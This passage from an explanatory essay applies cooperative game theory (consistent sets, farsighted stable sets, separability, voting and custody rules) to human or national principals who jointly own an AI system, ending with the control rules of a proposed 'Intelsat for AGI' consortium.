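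Suzuki and Muto found that the difference matters even in the prisoner's dilemma. When two players can only cooperate or refuse, both concepts give the same answers, so only mutual cooperation is stable if joint moves are possible. They then let each player choose a probability of cooperating, to approximate a choice among many degrees of cooperation. In their example, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse, while a player who refuses alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the players cooperate with probabilities s1 and s2, player 1 expects 1 − s1 + 4·s2, and player 2 expects 1 − s2 + 4·s1.

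The stable set with joint moves still gives essentially one outcome, which is efficient. But the largest consistent set now includes every outcome that gives each player at least the 1 it can guarantee itself. Mutual refusal is among them, although both players could move together to 4 each, because player 1 has to consider that player 2 might then lower its probability of cooperating from 1 to 1/4. Player 2 would then expect 4.75 and player 1 would expect 1, no more than under mutual refusal. In the simpler game, player 2 could only refuse completely, and the exploitation couldn't last. With intermediate degrees of cooperation, player 2 can exploit player 1 while still leaving it the 1 it can guarantee itself. Suzuki and Muto conclude that the largest consistent set gives no useful prediction in games with many alternatives.

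This is a problem for applying it to shared AIs, because the principals can cooperate to many degrees. For example, they can hand over only some of their data, or use the joint model for some purposes and a private one for others. Each added degree of cooperation creates more possible endings to a chain of defections, and a new ending can deter a principal from defecting from the shared AI or returning to it.

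The definition also doesn't account for how likely a bad ending is or how bad it would be. In the original example, A gives up 1.5 for a chance at 3. If q is the probability that B later leaves for C, A expects 3(1 − q) from leaving and should stay only if q is at least one half. B runs no risk in that chain, since it gets 2 with A or 3 with C. Suppose instead that each principal can get 1.4 alone rather than 0. A then risks losing 0.1 to gain 1.5, and expects 3 − 1.6q from leaving, so it should leave unless it is about 94% sure that B will leave it. The three-way AI is in the largest consistent set in both cases, because A could end up with less than 1.5. The definition doesn't settle whether B would actually leave A.

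Mauleon and Vannetelbosch raise the related problem that the largest consistent set allows a player to choose one move even when another would certainly give a higher payoff. They find this "somewhat less disturbing than it seems", because Chwe was only trying to exclude states with confidence. That defence is fair, but it limits what a consortium can learn from the concept. Its members have a serious problem if their arrangement is excluded, as the three-way AI was when A could get 2.2 alone, but if it is included, they learn only that some expectations about later defections would deter everyone from leaving.

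### Cautious defectors

Chwe's definition can treat a defection as deterred even though the defector can't lose by it. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch propose a narrower set, the largest cautious consistent set, to address this. In one of their examples, player 1 gets a payoff of 1 and can leave for a state where it gets 2. From there, player 2 may move and return player 1's payoff to 1, or players 1 and 3 may team up and raise it to 3. Chwe's definition keeps the original state because player 1 might end up with 1 again. But player 1 ends up with either 1 or 3, so a sensible player would leave.

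To correct this, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch require defectors to assign a positive probability to every possible ending. The possible endings are the state the defectors move to, if it has survived so far, and each surviving state that indirectly dominates it. A defection is deterred only if some assignment of such probabilities leaves at least one defector with an expected payoff no higher than its present one. No assignment does this in the example, because any positive chance of getting 3 raises player 1's expected payoff above 1. The rest of the procedure, including deletion in rounds, is unchanged.

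The change can make a large difference. They apply it to four identical agents who produce a public good, from which outsiders benefit too:

| Grouping | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|
| All four together | 5.28 |
| Three together, one alone | 4.08 in the group, 8.13 alone |
| Two pairs | 4.87 |
| One pair, two alone | 3.42 in the pair, 5.10 alone |
| All alone | 3.50 |

The largest consistent set contains the first three groupings. A member of the group of three gets 4.08 and would get 5.10 by leaving. After it leaves, all four might unite and a different agent might then leave, which would put the first one back in a group of three with 4.08. Under Chwe's definition, this possibility deters the departure. A cautious agent leaves anyway, because the worst it can end up with is the 4.08 it already gets, and the other endings are better. This eliminates the group of three, and the next round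 eliminates the two pairs. The pairs had been deterred from merging because one agent might then leave and the other three would each get 4.08, but that ending is no longer possible. Only the arrangement with all four together survives.

Mauleon and Vannetelbosch prove that this happens in a whole class of games. The players must be identical and share equally within each coalition. Outsiders must gain when other coalitions merge, members of smaller coalitions must do better than members of larger ones, and anyone must gain by leaving a coalition to act alone. Total payoff must be highest when everyone is in one coalition. With six firms that can form cartels, the largest consistent set contains six of the eleven possible combinations of coalition sizes, including one where total profit is about a quarter lower than in the full cartel. The cautious set contains only the full cartel.

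Threats can also disappear without any change in how the players reason. When Mauleon and Vannetelbosch charge the six firms a monitoring cost that rises with the size of the cartel, only the full cartel is stable under Chwe's own definition. The cost makes several partial cartels worse for their members than having no cartel at all, so no firm expects them to last. Groupings that were stable because firms feared those partial cartels then stop being stable too.

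The theorem doesn't cover A, B and C, because they aren't identical and a principal left alone gets 0 whether or not the other two merge. Assuming caution rules out only one of their five states, the one in which nobody shares an AI. When A and B leave that state together, A ends with 3 or 0, so any positive chance of 3 is better than the 0 A gets by staying. The three-way AI and the three pairs remain.

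The cautious set can also be empty. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch give a game with two lasting states. In one, player 1 gets 2 and players 2 and 3 get 1 each. In the other, player 1 gets 1 and players 2 and 3 get 2 each. In either state, whoever is dissatisfied can start a chain that ends in one of the two states, and so can't end up worse off. The cautious definition therefore deletes both states, although Chwe's definition keeps both. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch prove that the cautious set is never empty if no sequence of moves can lead back to its starting point, but this condition fails when principals can rejoin a shared AI after leaving it.

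Caution also doesn't stop unlikely threats from deterring defectors. Defectors may assign any probabilities to the possible endings, as long as none is zero, so they can give almost all the weight to a single ending in which one of them loses. When each principal can get 1.4 alone, A is still deterred from leaving the three-way AI, because a 95% probability that B will desert it lowers its expected payoff to 1.48. The cautious set rules out deterrence by endings in which the defectors lose nothing, but a small loss that A has no reason to expect can still deter it.

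## Does the core survive when principals look ahead?

The largest consistent set rules out few states because a single possible bad outcome is enough to deter a defector. The main alternative is the farsighted stable set, F, which replaces ordinary dominance with indirect dominance in von Neumann and Morgenstern's two conditions. No state in F indirectly dominates another state in F, and every state outside F is indirectly dominated by some state in F.

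This definition answers Harsanyi's critique. If a coalition leaves a state x in F only because it expects to end up at a better state z, also in F, then z indirectly dominates x and F fails internal stability. So in the example of D's walkout, the equal split and the split on D's terms can't belong to the same farsighted stable set, although every ordinary stable set contains both.

Whether either split can be stable by itself depends on what a coalition may do when it moves. Theorists have tried two sets of rules, which lead to nearly opposite conclusions about the core.

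### If defectors could set everyone's payoffs

Ray and Vohra compare the two sets of rules in a game with three players. Suppose principals 1, 2 and 3 share an AI worth 6 and can divide that value as they like. Any two of them could get a total of 3 from their own AI, and one alone would get 0. A division is in the core if every pair gets at least 3, which means that nobody gets more than 3. It is in the interior of the core if every pair and every single principal gets strictly more than they could get on their own. The equal split (2, 2, 2) is in the interior. The division (3, 2, 1) is on the boundary because principals 2 and 3 get exactly the 3 they could get without principal 1.

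Harsanyi kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's convention that a coalition that moves also chooses everyone else's payoffs. This is harmless if players look only one move ahead, because a coalition then compares only its own payoffs. It matters a great deal if players look further ahead, because the outsiders' payoffs determine whether they will move next.

For example, principal 3 can use this power to get from (2, 2, 2) to (1, 1, 4):

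1. Principal 3 takes 0 and assigns all 6 to principal 1, which gives (6, 0, 0).
2. Principal 2 takes 0 and assigns all 6 to principal 3, which gives (0, 0, 6).
3. Principals 1 and 2 take 1 each and leave 4 to principal 3, which gives (1, 1, 4).

Each mover ends with more than it had when it moved. Similar chains lead to (1, 1, 4) from every other division, so (1, 1, 4) is a farsighted stable set by itself under these rules. This is odd because principals 1 and 2 could leave and get 1.5 each. But no chain leads to (2, 2, 2). Every division adds up to 6, so no move from one division to another can make all three principals better off, and the last coalition to move must be smaller. A pair would need to secure 4 to bring about (2, 2, 2), but it can secure only 3.

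Béal and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If each player alone gets 0 in a TU game and some coalition smaller than the full group can get more than 0, then every farsighted stable set consists of a single division. In that division, the members of some smaller coalition each get a positive payoff and together get no more than they could secure without the others. All such divisions are stable, and none is in the interior of the core. In the example, the stable divisions give everyone something and at least one principal 3 or more.

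Their own example of foresight is a bankrupt firm that leaves 7 to four creditors, who claim 13, 9, 21 and 4. The three large creditors can together secure the 3 that remains after they pay the small creditor in full. No other group short of all four can secure anything. The Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing joint gains, gives the large creditors 2 each and the small one 1. But the small creditor can get 4 through a chain of three moves. It assigns the whole 7 to the third creditor, the first two take everything away from the third, and all three large creditors then settle for a total of 3. This chain works only because a creditor who is owed 4 can decide that another creditor gets 7.

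Taken at face value, these results mean that foresight destabilizes exactly the arrangements that look safest, those in which every group would lose by leaving. Ray and Vohra object to the rules that produce these results. They also point out that under these rules a player who contributes nothing to any coalition may get a positive payoff.

### Coalitional sovereignty

Ray and Vohra replace Harsanyi's divisions of the full total with states that also record the coalitions, each with payoffs that are feasible for it. They then impose two conditions on moves:

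- If a coalition T moves, every existing coalition that has no member in T stays together and keeps its payoffs.
- From any state, any coalition T can form and choose any efficient list of payoffs from its own feasible set.

Ray and Vohra call the principle behind these conditions coalitional sovereignty, since each group controls only its own affairs. The conditions don't settle what happens to the rest of a group that T has broken up, such as how principals 1 and 3 divide their joint payoff of 3 if principal 2 leaves the three-way AI. Ray and Vohra's main theorem holds however this is settled. But the condition on untouched coalitions depends on the assumption that outsiders' actions don't affect a coalition's feasible set, and Ray and Vohra note that it would need changing otherwise.

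Under sovereignty, principal 3 can no longer force a move to (1, 1, 4). When it leaves, principals 1 and 2 still share an AI worth 3 to them, and principal 3 has no say in how they divide that value. If they take 1.5 each, neither will move to a state that gives them 1, and principal 3 can't change anything alone. So (1, 1, 4) doesn't indirectly dominate this state and therefore fails external stability.

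### Separable payoffs

A list of payoffs u can be stable by itself exactly when it is what Ray and Vohra call separable. This requires u to be efficient, meaning that no feasible list gives someone more and nobody less. It also requires that if any collection of non-overlapping groups leaves out at least one player, and each group could secure its members' payoffs in u by itself, then some group among the players left out could do the same.

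Their theorem is that the states with payoffs u form a farsighted stable set exactly when u is separable. (There may be several such states, because different groupings can produce the same payoffs.) The connection with the core is close:

- Every division in the interior of the core is separable. No smaller group can secure its members' payoffs, so there is nothing to test.
- Every separable list of payoffs is in the core. Suppose a coalition T could block u. Then T could secure its payoffs in u with something to spare. By the test, some group outside T could secure its own payoffs too, then another, until the groups include everyone. Together they could give every player at least its payoff in u and the members of T more, so u would not be efficient.

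Some divisions on the boundary of the core, such as (3, 2, 1), fail the test. Principals 2 and 3 could get the same 2 and 1 from an AI of their own, but principal 1 would be left out and can't get 3 alone. Once principals 2 and 3 have their own AI, they have no reason to return, so (3, 2, 1) can't overturn that arrangement.

To prove that a separable payoff allocation u is stable, Ray and Vohra construct a chain that leads to it from any other state. Each player's target is its payoff in u. Since u is efficient, at least one player gets less than its target in the other state.

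1. A player who has less than its target and shares a coalition leaves that coalition. Players continue to leave one at a time until everyone who is below target is alone.
2. If nobody has reached their target, the players form the groups that produce u. Otherwise, the players who have reached their targets are in coalitions that can secure those targets. By separability, some group of the lone players can secure its targets as well, so it forms. This repeats until nobody is below target.

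At the end every player has at least its target, and nobody has more because u is efficient. Every player who moved was below its target at the time, so each was willing to move.

Foresight rules out the interior of the core without sovereignty, but the theorem shows that foresight protects it when sovereignty holds. The theorem also covers some games in which the core has no interior. Vohra and Ray (2018) prove in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* that the payoffs from a competitive equilibrium in an exchange economy are separable. Their proof assumes that consumers can always be made a little better off and strictly prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either bundle. If principals trade their shares of a joint AI in a market like this, the market outcome would be farsightedly stable even when other core outcomes are not.

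### A walkout between two core divisions

Both (2, 2, 2) and (1.6, 2.2, 2.2) are in the interior of the core in the three-principal game, so each is a farsighted stable set by itself. Each must therefore indirectly dominate the other. The following chain, derived here from Ray and Vohra's proof, leads from the equal split to the other division. It assumes that principals who remain together after someone leaves split their total equally.

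| Move | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: all three share the AI equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Principal 2 walks out | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Principal 3 leaves too | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three reunite | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Principal 2 compares 2.2 with 2 when it walks out, and principal 3 compares 2.2 with 1.5. Principal 1 ends up worse off, but at the last move it must choose between 1.6 and 0.

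A chain of the same kind leads back. From (1.6, 2.2, 2.2), principal 1 leaves because it expects to end with 2. Principals 2 and 3 then have 1.5 each, and principal 2 leaves as well. Finally, all three reunite at the equal split.

After principal 2 leaves, principals 1 and 3 have 3 between them, but their targets add up to 3.8. However they divide the 3, equally or not, at least one of them is below target and willing to leave. The same is true throughout the interior of the core, where no pair can secure its targets, which is why the theorem doesn't depend on how the remaining principals share their total.

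Principal 3 didn't have to leave in this chain, because both remaining principals would already get more than 1.5 by reuniting. Its departure matters when the target gives principal 1 less than 1.5. If the target were (1.4, 2.3, 2.3), principal 1 would rather keep 1.5, so principal 3 would have to leave first to reduce principal 1's payoff to 0.

Each division is therefore stable only if the principals expect the same outcome from a walkout. If they all expect to return to (2, 2, 2), principal 2 gains nothing by leaving. If they all expect (1.6, 2.2, 2.2), principal 2 will leave the equal split, and principal 1 can't prevent it. With the right shared expectation, any division that gives each principal more than 0 but less than 3 can be stable, even (0.1, 2.95, 2.95). So the theory narrows the possible terms no further than the core does. A consortium could try to create the expectation by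 writing the terms of return into its charter. But the charter helps only if the members believe they would still apply those terms after a walkout, when refusing a worse offer would cost them money.

The game is convex, so its only ordinary stable set is the whole core, which contains both the equal split and (1.6, 2.2, 2.2). With foresight, each division can be stable only as a set by itself.

Still, foresight doesn't threaten the shared AI itself in this game, only its terms. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"*, prove that the game's only farsighted stable sets are the single divisions in the interior of the core. They further assume that when a group loses some members, the rest stay together, and a fixed, continuous rule sets their new payoffs so that they all gain, all lose or all stay the same. Under this assumption, every stable state has all three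 principals sharing one AI.

Ray and Vohra suspected that, in TU games generally, farsighted stable sets with several different payoff lists appear only when no list is separable, as in many games decided by votes or vetoes. They had supporting examples but no general proof.

### When each coalition has one possible payoff list

The dispute over outsiders' payoffs doesn't arise for A, B and C, because each possible coalition has only one payoff list, so a defector has nothing to dictate. For hedonic games like this one, Diamantoudi and Xue proved in 2003 that every core state is a farsighted stable set by itself if no player is indifferent between two coalitions it could belong to.

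Ray and Vohra derive this result from their theorem. Suppose some group could secure what its members get in a core state. If the group doesn't already exist, its members must all strictly prefer it to their present coalitions, since none of them is indifferent. They would then block the state, so it couldn't be in the core. Any such group must therefore be an existing coalition, and the players it leaves out are in existing coalitions too, so the payoffs are separable.

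The proviso about indifference matters for the three-way AI. In the original example it gave each principal 1.5, and the core was empty. Changing that payoff gives three cases:

| Payoff to each principal from the three-way AI | Core | Farsighted stable set |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | empty | none |
| Exactly 2 | the three-way AI | none |
| Between 2 and 3 | the three-way AI | the three-way AI |

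Suppose the three-way AI gives each principal 2.1, and A and B have set up their own AI, which gives A 3 and B 2. A would not agree to move directly to the three-way AI, because A would give up 3 for 2.1. But B, who would gain from the move, can break up the pair alone and count on A to accept 2.1 afterwards. Once B leaves, everyone has 0, and all three unite. The three-way AI therefore overturns every other state. No other state overturns it, because every chain away from it would need the help of a principal who ends with 2 or less.

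Foresight helps the shared AI here. With ordinary dominance, the three-way AI is in the core but can't overturn the pairs, which overturn one another in a cycle, so the game has no ordinary stable set. Principals who don't look ahead would stay in the three-way AI if they started there, but might never return to it once a pair had left.

If the payoff is exactly 2, B has no reason to leave A, and the cycle among the pairs returns. No principal would gain by leaving the three-way AI in this case either, so checking the core doesn't distinguish the two cases. For a real consortium, this means that at least one member of each potential breakaway group needs to be strictly better off in the shared AI, not just no worse off, and by enough to make them come back.

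The same result applies when A can get 2.2 from its own AI and the three-way AI again gives each principal 1.5. The only core state is the one in which B and C share an AI and A runs its own, and no principal is indifferent between coalitions, so this state is a farsighted stable set by itself. Looking ahead doesn't make the three-way AI stable in this case.

In some hedonic games, it is also clear which expectation will prevail when players look ahead. Suppose every subset of the players contains a coalition that each of its members likes best among those they could form within the subset. If preferences are also strict, there is exactly one core state, and Diamantoudi and Xue proved that this state by itself is the only farsighted stable set. The condition on subsets holds, for example, if all principals rank the possible coalitions in the same order. It fails in the cycle of A, B and C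 because each principal wants a different partner.

Matching markets, where players form pairs, follow the same pattern. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern farsightedly stable sets in two-sided matching* (Mauleon, Vannetelbosch and Vergote, 2011) shows that in one-to-one markets, a set of matchings is farsightedly stable exactly when it consists of a single matching in the core. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (Atay, Funck and colleagues, 2023) extends part of this result to markets where couples of doctors apply for hospital posts together. It shows that a single matching is a farsighted stable set exactly when no group of hospitals and couples would want to break it.

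One of their examples shows how foresight leads out of a cycle. It has three hospitals and two couples, with one stable matching and three others that overturn one another in a cycle. Direct moves don't lead from the cycle to the stable matching. But a hospital that foresees the stable matching can dismiss its current doctor and leave the post empty for a while. The doctor and their partner are then willing to accept the two posts they hold in the stable matching, one of which is at the same hospital. The hospital plays the role that B plays when it leaves A.

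Atay and colleagues also found a limit to the pattern. In markets with couples, a farsighted stable set can contain several matchings, none of them stable by the usual test, even when a stable matching exists. A core state still survives foresight in such a market, but foresight can also support sets of states outside the core.

### Games without a farsighted stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that there could be "no concessions as regards existence". They wanted a theory that gives an answer for every game, but some games have no farsighted stable set. The original example of A, B and C is one of them. Ray and Vohra use a close variant, known as a roommate game, in which the pairs have the same payoffs but all three together can copy whatever any pair could do. This variant also has an empty core and neither an ordinary nor a farsighted stable set.

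If defectors could set outsiders' payoffs, the roommate game would have a solution. A result by Bhattacharya and Brosi (2011) implies that the payoffs (3, 2, 0) would be stable by themselves. Starting from (0, 3, 2), A could move alone and reduce B's payoff from 3 to 0, and B would then accept 2 from A. With sovereignty, B keeps its 3 and has no reason to accept 2. The easier existence results for the older definition therefore depend partly on powers that real defectors are unlikely to have.

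In 2015, Ray and Vohra had found no TU game without a farsighted stable set, and they left open whether one exists. Lucas's ten-player game has no ordinary stable set, but it has farsighted ones. The division Diamantoudi and Xue found there isn't separable, because the five odd-numbered players can secure their 0.8 each by themselves, while the even-numbered players can secure nothing without them.

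But if the odd-numbered players get 0.9 each and the others 0.1, the division is separable. The only coalitions that can secure these payoffs are the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, each with a total of 1, and combinations of these pairs. If some but not all of the pairs split off, the remaining pairs can still secure their payoffs. The division is therefore a farsighted stable set, even though the core of this game has no interior.

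For games without a farsighted stable set, Atay and colleagues propose the DEM farsighted stable set, which always exists in their markets. It keeps external stability but replaces internal stability with the requirement that any move out of the set can be followed by a return that leaves at least one of the movers no better off. The set must also be as small as these two requirements allow.

In the original example of A, B and C, any two of the three pairs' AIs form such a set. For example, the AI of A and B and the AI of B and C form one, because the AI of A and B overturns the AI left out, that of C and A. None of these sets includes the three-way AI, whereas the largest consistent set did. These sets give a more definite answer, but it's hard to say why the included states are stable. B and C would both gain by moving from the AI of A and B to their own, and the definition allows this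 because both states are in the set.

### When looking ahead makes no difference

A game satisfies dominance invariance if one state indirectly dominates another only when it also dominates it directly, so a chain of moves never achieves anything that a single move couldn't. Kimya (2022), in *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance*, uses this condition to find out when the different theories of stability agree. Under this condition, the farsighted stable sets are the same as the ordinary ones.

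Dominance invariance doesn't guarantee that any of these sets exist. Kimya's example is a cycle of three states, each directly dominating the one before it. If a dominance-invariant game also has no infinite chain in which each state directly dominates the one before it, the game has exactly one farsighted stable set, which is also the largest consistent set. The optimistic and pessimistic views of later defections then lead to the same conclusion, so a consortium wouldn't need to know how its members judge uncertain threats.

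When there are finitely many states, Kimya finds the set by labeling as stable every state that no other state dominates, removing every state that a stable state dominates, and repeating both steps with the states that are left.

One example, adapted from Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, has a ruling group whose members can expel one another. Suppose principals X, Y and Z control an AI, and X has 2 units of power while Y and Z have 1 each. A subgroup can expel the others if it has more power than they do. Each principal wants to be in the final group and, among groups that include them, prefers one with less total power because their own share is larger.

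X and Y could expel Z, but X would then have more power than Y and would expel Y too. Y should therefore refuse, and so should Z if X proposes to expel Y. X can't expel both at once, because its 2 units are not more than the 2 that Y and Z hold together. The procedure gives the same answer. X alone is stable because nobody is left to expel anyone, and this excludes the two groups of X with one other. The group of all three is then stable, because only those two groups could overturn it. The ordinary stable set already contains the group of all three, although the core excludes it because X and Y can block it.

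Dominance invariance also holds in what Kimya calls beeline games. In these, any coalition that can start a path to a state can also move there directly, so a ruse has no purpose. For example, a constitution might let the group in power switch to any other arrangement at once. Jordan's pillage games, which Ray and Vohra discuss, are similar. In them, a group can take from others if it has more power than those who would lose. The group that starts a chain must have more power than those who lose by its end, so it could have taken what it wanted in one step.

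These conditions are very restrictive. Kimya proves that dominance invariance fails in every TU game in which the grand coalition has a positive total, assuming that a player alone gets 0 and that adding members never lowers a coalition's total. The proof starts with a smallest coalition that has a positive total, in which one member, k, gets three quarters. Another member, j, walks out, which leaves everyone in the coalition with 0 because no smaller group can get anything. They then all agree to re-form the coalition with j getting three quarters. In a direct move between the two divisions, only j would gain, and j can't impose it alone. Principals who can divide a positive total freely will therefore always have some divisions that withstand a direct challenge but not a walkout like D's.

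## How do voting rules and custody of the weights change the answer?

D's walkout worked because E and F could do much less without D. If they had been able to carry on unharmed, D would have ended with nothing. A principal's potential gain from leaving therefore depends on what the others lose, which in a shared AI depends largely on voting and custody. Voting rules determine which groups can decide what the AI does. Custody rules determine who holds the computing power and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. (These are unrelated to the bargaining weights w1 and w2 in Critch's sum.) A principal can have many votes but be unable to run the AI without the others, or the reverse.

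The standard model of a voting rule is a simple game. A coalition either wins the whole prize, set at 1 here, or gets nothing, and if a coalition wins, the players outside it can't win. Vohra and Ray note that theorists have used such games to study parliaments and committees. The winners can divide the prize as they like, so the model suits financial returns better than a dispute over the AI's aims.

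### Any two of three principals

Suppose any two of P, Q and R can control their shared AI, and the prize is 1 whether two or three of them take part. This is the same game as the vote over computing time, with a smaller prize, so the core is empty. The three even splits, which give two principals 0.5 each and the third nothing, form an ordinary stable set, and Ray and Vohra show that they also form a farsighted one.

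External stability takes only one move, as with ordinary dominance, because in any state outside the set two principals each have less than 0.5 and can take 0.5 each.

To check internal stability, suppose R wants to get from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). Q would lose, and P would get 0.5 either way, so neither has a reason to help. R can leave, but P and Q would still control the AI, so R's departure wouldn't hurt them the way D's could hurt E and F. Under coalitional sovereignty, the rule that defectors can't dictate outsiders' payoffs, P and Q keep 0.5 each and the chain stops.

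Other customs are also stable when the parties have foresight. In the vote over computing time, one such custom gives R a fixed sixth of the prize and lets P and Q divide the rest in any way. If P walks out to get more at Q's expense, Q and R still control the AI and lose nothing, so they can ignore P. If R has more than a sixth, P and Q can both withdraw, which leaves nobody in control, and all three then agree to a division that gives R a sixth and both P and Q more than before. Foresight therefore doesn't determine whether R is an equal partner, an outsider or the holder of a small fixed share.

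When principals have unequal votes, a winning coalition can split the prize in proportion to its members' votes. Suppose one large principal has two votes, three small ones have one vote each, and three votes win. The large principal can win with any one small principal, or the three small ones can win together. One farsighted stable set consists of the states where the large principal gets 2/3 of the prize and a small partner gets 1/3, and the state where the three small ones get 1/3 each. If the large principal had three of the five votes, it could win alone and take everything.

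### Blocking minorities

Principals who can't win may still be able to stop everyone else from winning. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Supplement to "Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set"*, consider rules under which any k of n players can win, where k is more than half of n. Under every such rule, the states in which some k players get 1/k each and the others get nothing form a farsighted stable set, but not always an ordinary stable set.

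Suppose four of five players must agree, and the current division is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). Only players 4 and 5 have less than 1/4, so no equal split among four players dominates this division in the ordinary sense. But if players 4 and 5 withdraw together, everyone drops to 0, because the other three can't win alone. Players 4 and 5 can then form a winning coalition with two of the others, with 1/4 for each member. Those two accept because they now have nothing. If three votes were enough, players 4 and 5 would have no such power, because the other three could carry on without them.

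If all five must agree, each has a veto. Every smaller group gets nothing acting alone, so any division that gives all five something is in the interior of the core and is a farsighted stable set by itself. Vohra and Ray call a simple game oligarchic if the players with individual vetoes can win together. Oligarchic games always have farsighted stable sets with a single division, while every farsighted stable set in a non-oligarchic game contains several.

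### One indispensable principal

Suppose W holds the only copy of the weights, and G and H each own a data centre that can run the AI on its own. A second data centre adds no value, so W and G can get a total of 1, and so can W and H, or all three together. Every other group gets 0.

The only division in the core is (1, 0, 0), in the order W, G, H. If H received anything, W and G could leave and share it between them, and W and H could do the same if G received anything. G and H can't block (1, 0, 0) because they can do nothing without W. A competitive market gives the same result. Ray and Vohra describe an exchange economy in which one trader owns the only unit of one good, two others each own a unit of another good, and the goods are useful only in combination. The owner of the scarce good gets the whole benefit.

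Foresight undermines this result. The division (1, 0, 0) isn't separable, because G and H can get their 0 without W, but W can't get 1 without them. Once all three have separated, neither G nor H has a reason to return for a payoff of 0, so (1, 0, 0) can't overturn the state in which everyone is alone.

Ray and Vohra prove that each farsighted stable set of this game fixes W's share at some level c, greater than 0 and less than 1. The set includes every division of the remaining 1 − c between G and H. Any such c will do. With c = 0.4, for example, the set deals with every other state as follows:

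- If W gets more than 0.4, as in (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), G and H withdraw together. Everyone drops to 0, and all three then agree on (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). W accepts because the alternative is nothing.
- If W gets less than 0.4, W withdraws. Everyone drops to 0, and all three agree on a division that gives W 0.4.

Within the set, G and H can gain only at each other's expense. If G leaves to demand a larger share, W and H can still run the AI without losing anything, so neither has a reason to accept G's terms.

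W's share has to be the same throughout the set. Suppose one stable state gave W 0.4 and another gave W 0.6 and the other two players something each. W could leave the first arrangement, reduce everyone to 0 and return at 0.6, which would break internal stability. In a typical ordinary stable set of the same game, by contrast, W's share takes every value from 1, at (1, 0, 0), down to 0.

W's custody of the weights is therefore worth less than the core suggests, because W needs somebody's computing power. But G and H can exploit this only by withdrawing together. In the example, H must be willing to wait for 0.3, although W might offer it 0.2 for a separate deal that leaves G with nothing. Indirect dominance requires only that H prefer 0.3 to what it has when it moves, and does not account for any better offers. It also gives no reason to expect a share of 0.4 for W instead of 0.9.

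### A small surplus from full cooperation

Ray and Vohra prove in their 2013 working paper that these sets disappear if the second data centre adds anything. Suppose W and one data centre can still get 1, but all three together can get 1.1. The core now has an interior, which consists of the divisions that give G and H something but less than 0.1 each, leaving W more than 0.9. Under the same assumption as before about how a pair left behind by a defector divides its new total, each of these divisions is a farsighted stable set by itself, and there are no other farsighted stable sets.

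The set with W's share at 0.4 fails in two steps. Assume that when one principal leaves, the other two share any loss equally.

1. The set can no longer include divisions that give G or H less than 0.1. From (0.4, 0.68, 0.02), H can leave, which reduces the total of W and G from 1.08 to 1 and their payoffs to 0.36 and 0.64. W now has less than 0.4 and leaves as well. All three then reunite at (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), where H gets five times what it had.
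2. The remaining divisions can't overturn everything outside the set. Consider (0.44, 0.64, 0.02). W has more than the 0.4 it could get in the set, and G has more than 0.6, the most it could get there. Only H would gain. If H leaves, W and G drop to 0.4 and 0.6, which is still as much as the set can offer either of them, so they stay together and H ends with nothing.

Without a surplus, W's share could be at any level, but with a surplus of 0.1 it must be more than 0.9. Such a large change is a reason to be careful with the fixed-share sets, because no real consortium could know that an extra data centre adds exactly nothing. With a surplus, neither G nor H can get more than it adds to the other two, and this limit is easier to apply. If the three together got 1.5, G and H could each get up to 0.5, and W might have to accept little more than 0.5. Principals who want a larger share of the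 benefits would therefore do better to add more to the group than to rely on a joint walkout.

### Votes and keys in Forethought's consortium

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no international governance organisation was running a frontier AI project and no national government was publicly known to run one. But proposals for such projects contain fairly specific control rules.

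Forethought calls its consortium "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. The draft treaty lists nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States holds 52% of the equity and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries get votes.

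Control over decisions, weights and data centres follows different rules:

| Power | Who can exercise it | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | the United States alone | the United States alone |
| Alignment targets, deployment and release of the weights | two thirds of the votes, including six of the nine founders | the United States, any four other founders, or more than a third of the votes |
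| Decrypting the weights | any six founders | any four founders |
| Shutting down the data centres | any one founder, if each can use the kill switches alone | nobody |

For ordinary decisions, the United States is like a principal with three of five votes. It can set its own terms for whatever those decisions control, and farsighted threats by other voters don't change this.

For major decisions, the United States is indispensable, as W was, because everyone else has only 48% of the equity. But it also needs other founders. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, counted as a share of all the equity, which is just above the two thirds needed. If one of the eight smaller founders with an average stake of about 1.9% refused, the rest would fall short and need votes from other countries.

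The requirement that six founders agree gives the smaller founders the position that G and H had. If we set aside the two-thirds vote for now and treat the benefits that depend on major decisions as a prize of 1, the core gives the whole prize to the United States, because it is the only founder with an individual veto. A farsighted stable set can instead fix the United States' share at a half. For example, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could get 0.02 each, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany divide the other 0.42.

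If the United States held 0.9 instead and the others had 0.0125 each, the last four could refuse to agree to anything, which would leave five founders, one too few to carry on. After everyone had dropped to 0, all nine could settle on the new terms, and each of the four could get 0.105. Within the set, at most three of the four can gain at once, because they divide a fixed amount. If three of them walked out, the remaining six founders could carry on.

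Forethought, without using game theory, similarly recommends that a small group of other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, which would give them more bargaining power. The analysis of G and H supports this advice, provided the coalition can withstand separate offers to its members.

The weak point in this illustration is the assumption that refusal reduces everyone to 0. If four founders block a change to the alignment targets, the AI may keep running under the old ones. The United States may be content with that, in which case the power to block changes gives the four founders little leverage over it. They would have more leverage before the first model was deployed, when a refusal would leave the United States without an AI from the project.

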